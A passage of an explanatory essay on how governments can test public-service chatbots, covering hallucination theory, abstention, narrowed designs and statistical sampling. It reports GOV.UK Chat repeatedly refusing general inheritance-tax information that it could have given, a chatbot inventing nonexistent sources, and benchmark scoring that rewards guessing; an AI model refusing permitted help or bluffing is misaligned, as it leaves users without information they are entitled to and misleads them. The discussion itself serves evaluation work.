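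Engineers can fix a missing document or a bad search without understanding why the model produces the words it does. The argument that no testing is enough is stronger when the model receives the right page and still gives a wrong answer, because trying to fix that with a new instruction or a new model may change other answers too.

### Rules change faster than tests

The minimum wage error differs from the others because no testing before release could have prevented it. $15 was the correct answer when the city launched the chatbot, so even a thorough test in October 2023 would have passed it. The rate rose at the start of 2024, and the chatbot was still giving the old one in April.

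Changing rules explain little of MyCity's record, since the cash law was three years old at the launch. The problem also affects leaflets and human advisers. A government usually knows when a rate will change, so a team can schedule the update and ask the chatbot about it again that day. The argument therefore holds against any assurance that ends at release, but a team can answer it by continuing to test.

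### What theorists have proved

All four arguments assume that a language model will keep producing some false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove a version of this assumption in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most of them work at OpenAI, which develops such models.

They start from a simpler task than writing an answer, which is deciding whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can double as a judge for this task if one counts an answer as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that judges badly must also be giving too much probability to wrong answers, so it will sometimes write them. Their first theorem puts this as

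$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta .$$

Here err is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of answers it misjudges when shown an equal mix of valid answers and random errors. The fraction is the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones, so it is small when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities at that threshold differ from the frequencies in its training data.

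The result has most force for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. Let sr be the share of the $N$ training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data. This share indicates how many facts the data leaves out altogether, much as a birdwatcher who keeps seeing species for the first time can infer that many others remain unseen. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

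$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta .$$

If a perfectly calibrated model is trained on 100 million examples about birthdays, 20 percent of which are answered only once, and each question has 364 wrong dates, the model will be wrong at least 18 percent of the time.

The theorem applies to base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, where a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It assumes that this text contains no errors (errors would probably make the result worse) and that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in the training data. The bound is also weak if δ is large. Government chatbots use models that developers have trained further, often in ways that disturb calibration, and the search supplies a relevant page with each question. When that page states New York's cash law,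 the model does not have to recall the law from training, as it would a stranger's birthday, so the theorem does not show that the chatbot must get the question wrong.

An earlier result, by Kalai and Vempala (2024), also needs careful interpretation. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the result's framework includes no user questions and treats as true only what the source of the training text contains. Under this framework, a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" if it produced a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks.

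The part of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* more relevant to chatbots in use is about how people grade them. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. Retrieval does not remove this incentive, because the model can still guess when the search finds nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence level $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. At $t = 0.9$ a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is 80 percent sure would score $0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$ point on average by answering, compared with zero for abstaining.

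Testers can correct bad scoring, so this finding counts more against a common way of testing than against testing itself. The theorems also do not imply that errors go undetected. A chatbot that got 18 percent of its answers wrong would fail even a small test with competent graders.

Kalai and colleagues also reject the popular claim that every language model must hallucinate. As a counterexample, they describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Los Angeles was taking a similar approach in 2024, when its chief information officer told the Associated Press that the city's chatbots used carefully selected content and no large language model.

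## The view that the chatbot must be narrowed until it can be tested

Supporters of narrowing accept that nobody can test an open-ended chatbot exhaustively, and conclude that a government should not release one. They argue that the endless range of possible answers is a design choice, and that designers can restrict it. Testers do not need to ask about visas if the chatbot covers only probate, and the chatbot cannot invent a law if it can only display texts that officials have approved.

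Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, make a similar argument about regulated software development. They advise teams to use a language model only where ordinary code is inadequate, to prefer tasks whose results are much easier to check than to produce, and to decide in advance what conditions a result must meet to be accepted. A chatbot that writes freely about tax fits this advice badly, because checking an answer takes nearly as much expertise as writing one.

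Designers can narrow a chatbot in several ways. Stricter designs leave testers less to judge, but they usually let the chatbot answer fewer questions.

### Answering only from official pages

The loosest restriction, which GOV.UK Chat uses, is to tell the model to answer only from the pages that the search fetched. Testers can then check each sentence of an answer against those pages. The model may not always follow this instruction, but testers can measure how often it answers questions that the pages do not cover.

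To test whether a chatbot abstains when its documents don't contain the answer, testers need questions that they know the documents cannot answer. Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) created such questions in *Know Or Not*, a project involving Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech. They split policy documents into single facts, had a model write a question and answer from each, and dropped questions that overlapped. They then removed one question-and-answer pair at a time and asked the model that question, so the correct response was always to abstain. A model grader only had to recognise a refusal, which is much easier than judging whether a statement about pensions is true.

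Their test set had 331 questions about immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained under some of the designs they tried.

| Instruction to the model | Text supplied | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Cite sources and say if nothing relevant is there | None | 1.8% |
| Cite sources and say if nothing relevant is there | The five most similar entries | 40.2% |
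| Use only the text supplied, otherwise abstain | All remaining entries | 49.2% |
| Use only the text supplied, otherwise abstain | The five most similar entries | 60.7% |

Even under the best of these designs, the model answered 39 percent of the questions. Only a third of those answers were at least partly correct, so about 26 of every 100 questions got a mostly wrong answer. Foo and colleagues also used a version of Google's Gemini with web search to check the answers, and it rated 59 percent of the mostly wrong ones as factual.

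Current models may well abstain more reliably than GPT-4o, which is old. But GPT-4o went from almost never abstaining to abstaining most of the time when the instructions and search changed, so a team has to run this test on its own system.

An answer can also follow the official pages but mislead by leaving something out. When Which? asked GOV.UK Chat about tax on rental income, the chatbot correctly gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance, the reporting limits and the 5 October deadline for registering. It did not say that landlords must choose between the allowance and deducting their actual expenses, or that mortgage interest is not a simple deductible expense. It also left out Making Tax Digital, the new reporting rules for landlords and self-employed people earning over £50,000. When asked directly about those rules, the chatbot explained them in detail, so it had access to the guidance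 but did not use it in the first answer.

### Asking for missing facts

A chatbot can also go wrong by answering before it has enough information about the user, such as whether a buyer's flat is in England or Scotland. One remedy is to have it ask questions first. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) introduces a test of this design for public benefits. The system starts with a programme's written requirements and must predict whether the user is eligible. It determines when it has enough information to do so, and should ask as few questions as possible.

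Where such requirements exist, testers can list every fact that matters, withhold one and check whether the chatbot asks for it. General guidance on topics like starting a business has no such list, so testers have to work out what the chatbot should have asked.

Users may also give conflicting facts. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, made faulty versions of 91 American tax cases. Some versions lacked a necessary number, such as the taxpayer's income, and others had an added sentence that contradicted a stated fact. They told six models to calculate the tax, or to return nothing if the facts did not determine it.

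The strongest models abstained when a number was missing, but usually still gave an answer when the facts contradicted each other. The four most accurate models abstained on at most 15 percent of the contradictory cases and gave the original answer on 63 to 76 percent. In one case, the text said that a married couple filed jointly and also that they filed separately. GPT-5 mini returned $6,621, the correct tax for filing separately, without indicating any problem.

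Sadowski and Chudziak then asked the same models, in a separate call, only whether the facts were complete and consistent. The four models flagged 75 to 83 percent of the contradictions. Abstaining on flagged cases reduced accuracy on the sound cases by at most 5.1 percentage points. Such a check is also easy to test, because a program can compare its output label with the correct one. Detection rates may be lower for real users, who seldom contradict themselves so plainly.

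### Abstaining when confidence is low

A team can also set a confidence threshold and have the chatbot abstain below it. Because a model's stated confidence is unreliable, one alternative is to run the question twice and answer only if the two runs agree. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested this on 100 tax calculations.

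| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | One run | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Two runs must agree | 73 | 9 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | One run | 74 | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Two runs must agree | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | One run | 48 | 52 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Two runs must agree | 42 | 13 | 45 |

Requiring two runs to agree cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 24 to 9 and lost only three correct ones. In the remaining 9, both runs gave the same wrong figure, so the method removes many random failures but does little about consistent ones. It is also harder to apply to an ordinary chatbot, because a program can easily compare two dollar amounts but not two paragraphs of advice.

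Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what errors and refusals would cost a taxpayer. They counted each refusal as $270, for the time or professional help needed to do the work another way. A wrong answer cost the amount overpaid or, for a large underpayment, a penalty of 20 percent of the shortfall. When DeepSeek-R1 answered every question, the average cost was $304, more than the $270 for refusing everyone. It fell to $94 when two runs had to agree. These estimates are rough, with a margin of $226 either way on the $304 figure, but they show how a system that is right three-quarters of the time could still leave taxpayers worse off than having no system.

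Raising the threshold further brings diminishing returns. In an invented example, a chatbot receives 1,000 questions and would get 900 right if it answered them all.

| Threshold | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Low | 855 | 45 | 100 | 5% |
| Medium | 735 | 15 | 250 | 2% |
| High | 495 | 5 | 500 | 1% |

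Moving from no threshold to a low one prevents 55 wrong answers and loses 45 right ones. Moving from medium to high prevents only 10 wrong answers and loses 240 right ones. The move from medium to high may be worthwhile if a mistake could lead to someone losing their home, but not if it sends them to the wrong form.

People who get no answer may give up, phone, or ask a consumer chatbot that has no such threshold. In a test by Which?, GOV.UK Chat repeatedly refused to say how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate. The tester rephrased the question at the chatbot's suggestion, asking how to reduce the estate's value "for inheritance tax purposes", but still got no answer. The cause was probably the ban on personal advice rather than low confidence, but the effect on the user was the same. GOV.UK explains which gifts and exemptions reduce the tax, so the chatbot could have given that general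 information without giving personal advice.

The Government Digital Service accepts some loss of usefulness. It would rather the chatbot gave a partial answer, or none, than a misleading one, and it describes balancing safety with natural conversation as a central design challenge. Which? reports that the chatbot offers no translation because the government cannot yet guarantee that translated answers will be accurate. This caution disadvantages people who read little English, and an error rate does not measure that disadvantage.

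### Choosing among approved answers

In a stricter design, the model writes nothing that the user sees. Officials write and approve, say, 500 answers. The model reads the user's question and returns the number of the best match, or "none", and the system displays the approved text unchanged.

Suppose someone asks, "How much tax will I pay on the rent from my flat?" With free generation, any statement in the model's answer may be wrong, and the model may omit a condition, as it did for Which?. If testers try 20 wordings of the question and run each five times, an expert must read 100 different answers for this question alone.

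With approved answers, the expert reads the text about letting a flat once, before release, and checks that it covers the choice between the allowance and actual expenses. Testers then only need to look for cases where the model chooses the wrong answer. For example, it might choose the text about letting a room in one's own home, which has different tax rules. Testers can write 20 wordings for each of the 500 answers and run each wording five times, which gives 50,000 results. A program can check them all because each result is just the number of the chosen answer. The program can also list the answers that the model most often confuses, and the team can then have the chatbot ask whether the user lives in the property. Experts can also judge in advance how much harm each likely mix-up would do.

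The testers still cannot try every wording. A user who lets out both a flat and a room needs two answers. The model may also choose the nearest text when it should return "none", so if nobody has written an answer about Scottish property tax, the buyer in Glasgow may get the English one every time. But it is much easier to look for gaps in a list of 500 texts than in everything a model might write.

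Health chatbots face the same issue under European medical device rules. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026) points out that if a system retrieves its answers from a store of approved documents, developers can trace each response to its source but must still validate the retrieval and matching. In some of these systems the model may also summarise or paraphrase the approved text, so testers have to check the wording again.

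### Calculating with fixed rules

A team can have ordinary code, rather than the model, decide questions such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The model extracts the relevant facts from the user's message, the code applies the rule, and the model explains the result. Testers can check the code in the usual way, including at the rule's boundaries.

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, measured how much this can improve accuracy. GPT-6 with web search calculated 66 percent of a set of American tax returns entirely correctly, while a program of fixed rules, also written by GPT-6, got all 51 returns in its final test right. To build the program, the researchers had GPT-6 turn each line of the tax forms into a small function, ran the functions on example returns, and had the model rewrite any that gave the wrong value. They then froze the program and tested it,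 without the model's involvement, on returns that had not been used to build it.

Engineers can trace an error in such a program to a particular part of the code and correct it, which critics say nobody can do with a language model. One version, written by GPT-5.5, got the refund line wrong, so every return that was due a refund was incorrect and the others were unaffected. The failure was consistent and large in scale, but it came from one function.

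A program can get a perfect score and still contain errors. The 51 returns exercised only about 73 percent of the program's branches, the alternative paths it can take for different taxpayers. For a stronger check, Han and colleagues drew 50 functions at random from a program written by Claude Opus 5.5 and compared each with a reference version. For 43 they obtained a formal proof that the two always agree, and no comparable proof is possible for a chatbot's free-text answers. Six of the other seven functions contained errors by the model. In the seventh, the error was in the reference version, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000.

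The model can still make mistakes when it passes facts to the code. Suppose a benefit requires an income below £20,000 before tax, and a user writes that they take home £1,500 a month. If the model enters £18,000, the code will approve someone whose income before tax may be over the limit. Showing users the extracted figures and asking them to confirm would catch some of these errors. The explanation needs testing too, although a program can at least check that it states the same result as the code.

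Fixed rules also suit only some questions. Han and colleagues chose tax forms because they are already close to software, whereas a rule that depends on "exceptional hardship" requires judgement. Building the rules by hand can be expensive. Han and colleagues note that Direct File, the American government's tax filing system, took more than two years and $16 million.

### Alaska's probate assistant

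The Alaska Court System tried to build a narrow chatbot and found even that hard to test. Its assistant, AVA, helps people with probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) reports that the team planned to finish in three months but took well over a year. The court's administrative director, Stacey Marz, said AVA had to be "100% accurate" because people could suffer serious harm by acting on a wrong or incomplete answer.

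AVA covers only probate in Alaska. According to the court's guide, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, it does not give legal advice, predict the outcome of a case or review documents. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* adds that the developers turned official material into vetted pairs of questions and answers, and that AVA asks users clarifying questions. But a language model still worded the replies. When the team asked during development where to get legal help, the chatbot suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, although Alaska has no law school. The team had trouble with such inventions whichever model it used.

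The team wrote 91 test questions, read AVA's answer to each and refined the system. The full list, in Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026), includes some that a probate assistant should decline or redirect, such as "Can you represent me?" and "My husband hits me." But staff had to review every answer, and repeating the full test took too long, so the team cut the list to 16 questions, a mixture of ones AVA had got wrong, complicated ones and common ones. Neither of the questions quoted here is on the short list. If the team relies on that list after an update, it will not find out whether AVA still handles them properly.

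The main obstacle was the work of reading the answers, since computing cost only about 11 cents for 20 queries under one setup. Restricting AVA to one area of law reduced the number of subjects to test, but a knowledgeable person still had to read each answer. Displaying the approved answers unchanged would have removed most of that work.

By the time it released AVA in January 2026, the court had lowered its ambitions. Marz had hoped the chatbot could reproduce the help that staff give at the court's self-help centre, but was no longer confident that a chatbot could do this, because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete. The court now keeps transcripts and says it may have outside organisations audit the answers and publish a report.

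### Whether a narrow chatbot offers more than search

AVA links to the court's web pages and tells users to check its answers there. Critics of narrowing may ask why people shouldn't simply search those pages. A chatbot that can only display approved texts does much the same job as a good search engine with well-written results. In the web pilot, even GOV.UK Chat, which writes its own answers, was only about as easy to use as the site's search.

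Supporters can reply that a narrow chatbot does some things a search box doesn't. It can ask whether a property is in Scotland before showing anything, and work out a result from the user's figures. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* points out that many benefits share requirements such as age and income, so an assistant could ask about these once, while separate web forms would ask each time. An online form could do some of this too, but the user would first have to find the right one.

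A more serious problem is that 500 approved answers would cover only a small part of the about 100,000 pages GOV.UK Chat draws on. The answers might still cover a large share of what people ask, if most questions concern a few common situations. A department could estimate that share from its call and search records before building anything.

Some teams try to control a chatbot's answers without limiting the questions it can take. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a chatbot for North Carolina's unemployment agency that first looks for a matching answer in a list of frequently asked questions and has a model write one only if it finds none. Officials can therefore check the answers to common questions in advance. But the model writes freely in response to unusual questions, which testers are least likely to have tried. Where a wrong answer could cause someone to lose a benefit or a home,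 it would be safer to pass users with unusual questions to a person.

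## What a sample of good answers proves

Even when a chatbot's scope is narrowed, testers can try only some of the possible questions and wordings, and have to infer how it will handle the rest. They can use statistics to work out how much they can justifiably infer, and the main results need only school mathematics.

### From good answers to a failure rate

A chatbot that fails on some share $p$ of users' questions may still, by luck, give good answers to all $n$ questions in a test. If each answer is good with probability $1-p$, independently of the others, the probability that all $n$ are good is $(1-p)^n$. A chatbot that fails on 1 percent of questions will answer 100 of them without a failure 37 percent of the time, so 100 good answers are weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent.

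Testers commonly accept a 5 percent risk of being fooled in this way. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives the number of questions they need:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} .$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Good answers needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1% (1 in 100) | 299 |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 2,995 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 |

For a small failure rate $p$, the number of good answers needed is about $3/p$, so showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many questions. This number does not depend on how many different questions citizens might ask. If testers draw their questions at random, 299 good answers prove as much about a chatbot that could face a billion different questions as about one that could face ten thousand. Testers can therefore estimate a failure rate even though the supply of possible questions is endless.

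About one in ten of GOV.UK Chat's answers is inaccurate, so it could not pass such a test if every inaccurate answer counted as a failure. The rule is more useful for severe errors, such as telling people they cannot claim a benefit they are entitled to. Testers can also allow a few failures if they ask more questions. To rule out a failure rate of 1 percent, they need 473 questions if they allow one failure and 628 if they allow two. Before starting, they have to decide how many failures to allow, because adding questions until the result looks acceptable gives a bad chatbot extra chances to pass.

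### The margin around 90 percent

When a sample contains many failures, testers usually report the score with a margin of error. For a score $\hat{p}$ on $n$ independent answers, the 95 percent margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} .$$

The team behind GOV.UK Chat reviewed 1,338 answers in its app pilot. A score of 90 percent on that many answers has a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, so the true figure would probably lie between 88.4 and 91.6 percent. The Government Digital Service does not say that its 90 percent score comes from exactly those answers. If it comes from a sample of similar size, sampling error is a minor source of doubt, and supporters of sampling are right that about a thousand answers can establish an average. Halving the margin would take four times as many answers, which would probably be a poor use of the graders' time.

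Teams also use samples to decide whether a new version is better than the old one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains why they should give both versions the same questions and compare the results question by question. In an invented example, the old version gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and the new one gets 920. If each version had its own random set of questions, the margin of error on the two-point difference would be about 2.5 points, and the improvement could be luck. If both had the same questions, and the new version corrected 30 answers and spoiled 10, the margin would fall to 1.2 points and the improvement would probably be real. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of chance variation, the choice of questions and the randomness of the model's answers. Using the same questions removes much of the first, and averaging several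 runs of each question reduces the second.

### What the average hides

Suppose one topic accounts for 1 question in 5,000, and the chatbot always gets it wrong. It might be the tax treatment of an unusual kind of pension, or a benefit that only a few hundred families can claim. A random sample of 1,338 questions contains none on this topic with probability

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{5000}\right)^{1338} \approx 0.77 ,$$

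or about three times in four. If the public asks ten million questions a year, the chatbot will give 2,000 wrong answers on this topic, and the testers will probably have had no sign of it.

Even if the sample includes a question on the topic, the testers may not recognise the problem. At 90 percent accuracy, the chatbot's answer would be one of about 134 inaccurate ones. To notice that the chatbot always fails on the topic, the testers would want at least two or three examples, and the probability of drawing two or more is only 3 percent. Correcting the answers on this topic would also raise the chatbot's overall accuracy by only 0.02 of a percentage point, far less than the margin of error.

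A chatbot could have 50 such topics, together making up 1 percent of questions. A sample of 1,338 would then include about 13 questions on them, spread over about 12 of the topics. The score would reflect the topics' total weight quite well, but the testers would see 13 mistakes that seemed mostly unrelated and would learn nothing about most of the 50 topics. A random sample can therefore measure the total harm from rare failures while missing most of the individual failures.

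### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas hold only if the test questions are a random sample of those that users will ask. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that engineers had no method for converting a figure from one environment to another. Suppose a chatbot gets 95 percent of simple questions right and 70 percent of complicated ones. If a fifth of the questions in a pilot are complicated, it scores 90 percent. If two-fifths of the public's questions are complicated, the same chatbot scores 85 percent. That five-point drop is three times the margin of error on 1,338 answers. The volunteers in GOV.UK Chat's app pilot all owned iPhones and had agreed to try a new product, so their mix of questions quite possibly differed from the public's.

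One remedy is to test on questions that real users have already asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this for OpenAI's models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply to estimate how often it would misbehave in use. The technology news site AlgeriaTech reports that the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and by about ten in the worst cases, and that the method could not reliably detect behaviour rarer than once in 200,000 messages. A government that has run a pilot can replay the questions people asked in it. For a first chatbot, it would have to use call-centre records or website searches, which people may word differently from questions to a chatbot.

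The answers must also be independent of one another. If testers write 50 questions, reword each 20 times and get 90 percent of the 1,000 answers right, counting these as 1,000 independent answers gives a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points. But if the chatbot treats all 20 wordings of a question alike, the testers have only 50 independent answers, and the margin is 8.3 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by repeatedly drawing a new set of questions at random from the original set, keeping all the paraphrases of each question together, and measuring how much the result varies.

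Follow-up questions in a conversation cause the same problem, because a chatbot that misunderstands the first question may also get the next two wrong. In its web pilot, the GOV.UK Chat team scored 419 conversations and 1,084 pairs of questions and answers. If the pairs came from those conversations, they count as between 419 and 1,084 independent answers, and the margin of error around a 90 percent score would be between 1.8 and 2.9 percentage points.

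Graders make mistakes too, and a larger sample doesn't remove a mistake that they make consistently. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that when a model does the grading, the usual standard errors ignore how results vary with the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions. In two applications, this made them 53 to 70 percent too small. The usual 95 percent intervals also contained the true value less often as the sample grew, because they narrowed around a figure that was slightly wrong. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to account for a model grader's mistakes in a release test. People label a small set of answers to estimate how often the grader misses bad answers and how often it flags good ones. Testers then adjust the pass mark for a much larger machine-graded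 set to allow for those errors and the uncertainty in measuring them.

Finally, the evidence applies only to the version the testers tried. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do. Suppose a chatbot gives 298 good answers and one bad one, and the team rewrites its instructions and then gets a good answer to the failed question. The team now has 298 good answers from the old version and one from the new version, which may fail questions the old one answered well. To make the claim about the new version, the team needs good answers to 299 fresh questions.

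### Sampling by topic and by severity

Testers can partly correct for what a random sample misses by using stratified sampling, which divides users' questions into groups and draws a set number from each. The groups can be topics, such as tax and visas, or levels of severity.

Here is an invented example in which the team can afford to grade 1,300 answers.

| Harm a wrong answer could do | Share of users' questions | Answers graded in a random sample (on average) | Answers graded when sampling by severity |
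|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 1,170 | 400 |
| Medium | 9% | 117 | 400 |
| High | 1% | 13 | 500 |

If testers grade 13 high-harm answers and all are good, the true failure rate in that group could still be as high as 21 percent. If they grade 500 and all are good, they can be 95 percent sure that the rate is below 0.6 percent. Testers can estimate the chatbot's overall error rate from the second design by weighting each group's result by its share of users' questions. If the error rates are 10 percent for low-harm questions, 5 percent for medium and zero for high, the overall error rate is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.09 \times 5 + 0.01 \times 0 = 9.45$ percent. The margin on this figure is 2.7 points, compared with 1.6 for the random sample. A government should usually accept the wider margin, because an extra point of uncertainty about the average matters less than not knowing whether the chatbot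 fails on the questions where failure does the most harm.

The team may have trouble finding 500 high-harm questions. If such questions make up 1 percent of what people ask, the 2,670 questions in GOV.UK Chat's app pilot would have included about 27. Experts can write more, but then the sample no longer consists only of real users' questions, and the experts' wording may be clearer than a worried claimant's.

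The number of good answers needed also grows with the number of groups. Showing that severe errors affect fewer than 1 percent of answers takes 299 good answers for one topic, or 5,980 for 20 topics. A topic with a true severe-error rate of 1 percent would still have a 5 percent chance of passing, so if all 20 topics had that rate, one would be expected to pass by luck. Keeping the risk of any such mistake below 5 percent across all the topics takes 597 good answers on each, or 11,940 in total.

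Above all, testers can only sample from groups they have thought of. If they list the rare pension topic separately, ten questions will reveal a chatbot that always gets it wrong, but if they include it in a broad "pensions" group, they may be as likely to miss the errors as before. Sampling by topic therefore helps only where someone knows which topics to separate.

### The argument from aircraft software

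Engineers faced the problem of very rare failures long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. Such software would run for an average of more than a million years between failures. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure, and they would need several for a good estimate.

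Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the common ones appear early and the rest appear ever more rarely. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which removing successive bugs had cut a program's failure rate from 98 percent of inputs to 0.08 percent. Projecting that trend forward, they estimated that reaching the required level would mean removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

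Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a period without any failures says about the future. For someone who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability, and has seen it run without failure for a time $t_0$, the probability that it will run without failure for a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t} .$$

The chance of repeating the same period without a failure is therefore only one in two. If the formula is applied to questions instead of hours, a chatbot that has given 3,000 answers without a severe error has a 50 percent chance of getting through the next 3,000 without one, and a 0.03 percent chance of getting through a year of ten million questions. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining other kinds of evidence, such as the developers' record with similar products, raises confidence, but not enough to support the strictest requirements.

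This argument does not transfer directly to government chatbots, because few people would demand that a chatbot be as reliable as an airliner's controls. Testing a chatbot can also be much faster than using it. Butler and Finelli acknowledge an exception to their argument for systems that receive few inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, their calculation gives 16 days of testing instead of a million years.

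Checking a chatbot's answers costs far more than generating them. At the price Alaska's court system paid for its probate assistant, 11 cents for 20 queries, generating the 29,956 answers needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would cost about $165. If an expert took five minutes to check each answer, the checking would take about 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Butler and Finelli had already warned that deciding whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observing that faster computers had made long tests feasible and that more of the doubt now concerned whether the test equipment and the means of judging results could be trusted. They also denied having set any fixed numerical limit. The strength of the claim testers can support depends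 on the system, the evidence available and how much testing someone will pay for.

A government department can reasonably expect to learn from sampling how accurate its chatbot is on average and on each major topic, and whether a new version is better than the last. With several thousand graded answers, the department can show that severe errors affect fewer than 1 answer in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 is possible but expensive, and a chatbot that gives ten million answers a year could still make up to 1,000 severe errors. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million would take about three million good answers and, at five minutes each, 250,000 hours of expert reading. No sample can show that the rate is zero.

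### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Researchers have recently looked for ways to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to happen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, start from the fact that a question can have a small probability of producing a bad answer even if one run of it looks fine. They estimate this probability for each test question and use the ten highest values to predict how bad the worst question in a much larger set will be. The reasoning comes from extreme value theory, which hydrologists also use to estimate the size of a very rare flood from a short record of smaller ones. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability of a bad answer that only one question in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The theory suggests that for large $n$

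$$-\ln(-\ln Q(n)) = c + d \ln n ,$$

where $c$ and $d$ are constants. The researchers fit this straight line to the test results and extend it to larger values of $n$.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, 34 percent of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the questions. A team can use an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten to decide that a problem deserves investigation, but such an estimate is a weak basis for a release criterion. The method also assumes that later users will ask the same mix of questions as the testers, so it does not correct for an unrepresentative sample.

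Testers can also ask the questions most likely to cause failures and then correct the estimate for that choice. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues used school mathematics problems in which a program can change the names and numbers. They calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10 percent would take ten million ordinary runs. But the failures were concentrated on certain values. In one set of problems, 82 percent of a model's errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. The researchers used a small random sample to find which values went with failures, then tested those values more often. If they used a value 50 times as often as random sampling would, they counted each failure on it as one-fiftieth of a failure. This gave the same precision with up to 156 times fewer runs. They also found that two models, both over 99.9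 percent accurate on the same problems, had failure rates that differed by a factor of 2.4.

A department could use this method for a benefit calculation, where a program can vary the income, savings and number of children and compute the right answer each time. Free-text advice is harder to test this way, because nobody has a list of the features that might matter or a program that can compute every correct answer. Kim and colleagues' results also suggest a weakness in sampling by topic. If a chatbot fails on a particular number or phrase, the failure may occur in every topic on the testers' list.

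In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply the same correction to the model instead of the questions. They alter the model's internal calculations so that it produces harmful answers more often, sample from this altered version, and weight each answer according to how likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing needs. They also found that rewording a question could greatly change the probability of a harmful answer, even when the meaning stayed much the same. For one question about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised that probability from below one in a million to 19 percent in a small model called Phi-4. Testers who precisely measure the risk of one wording may therefore learn little about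 the risk when another user words the question differently.

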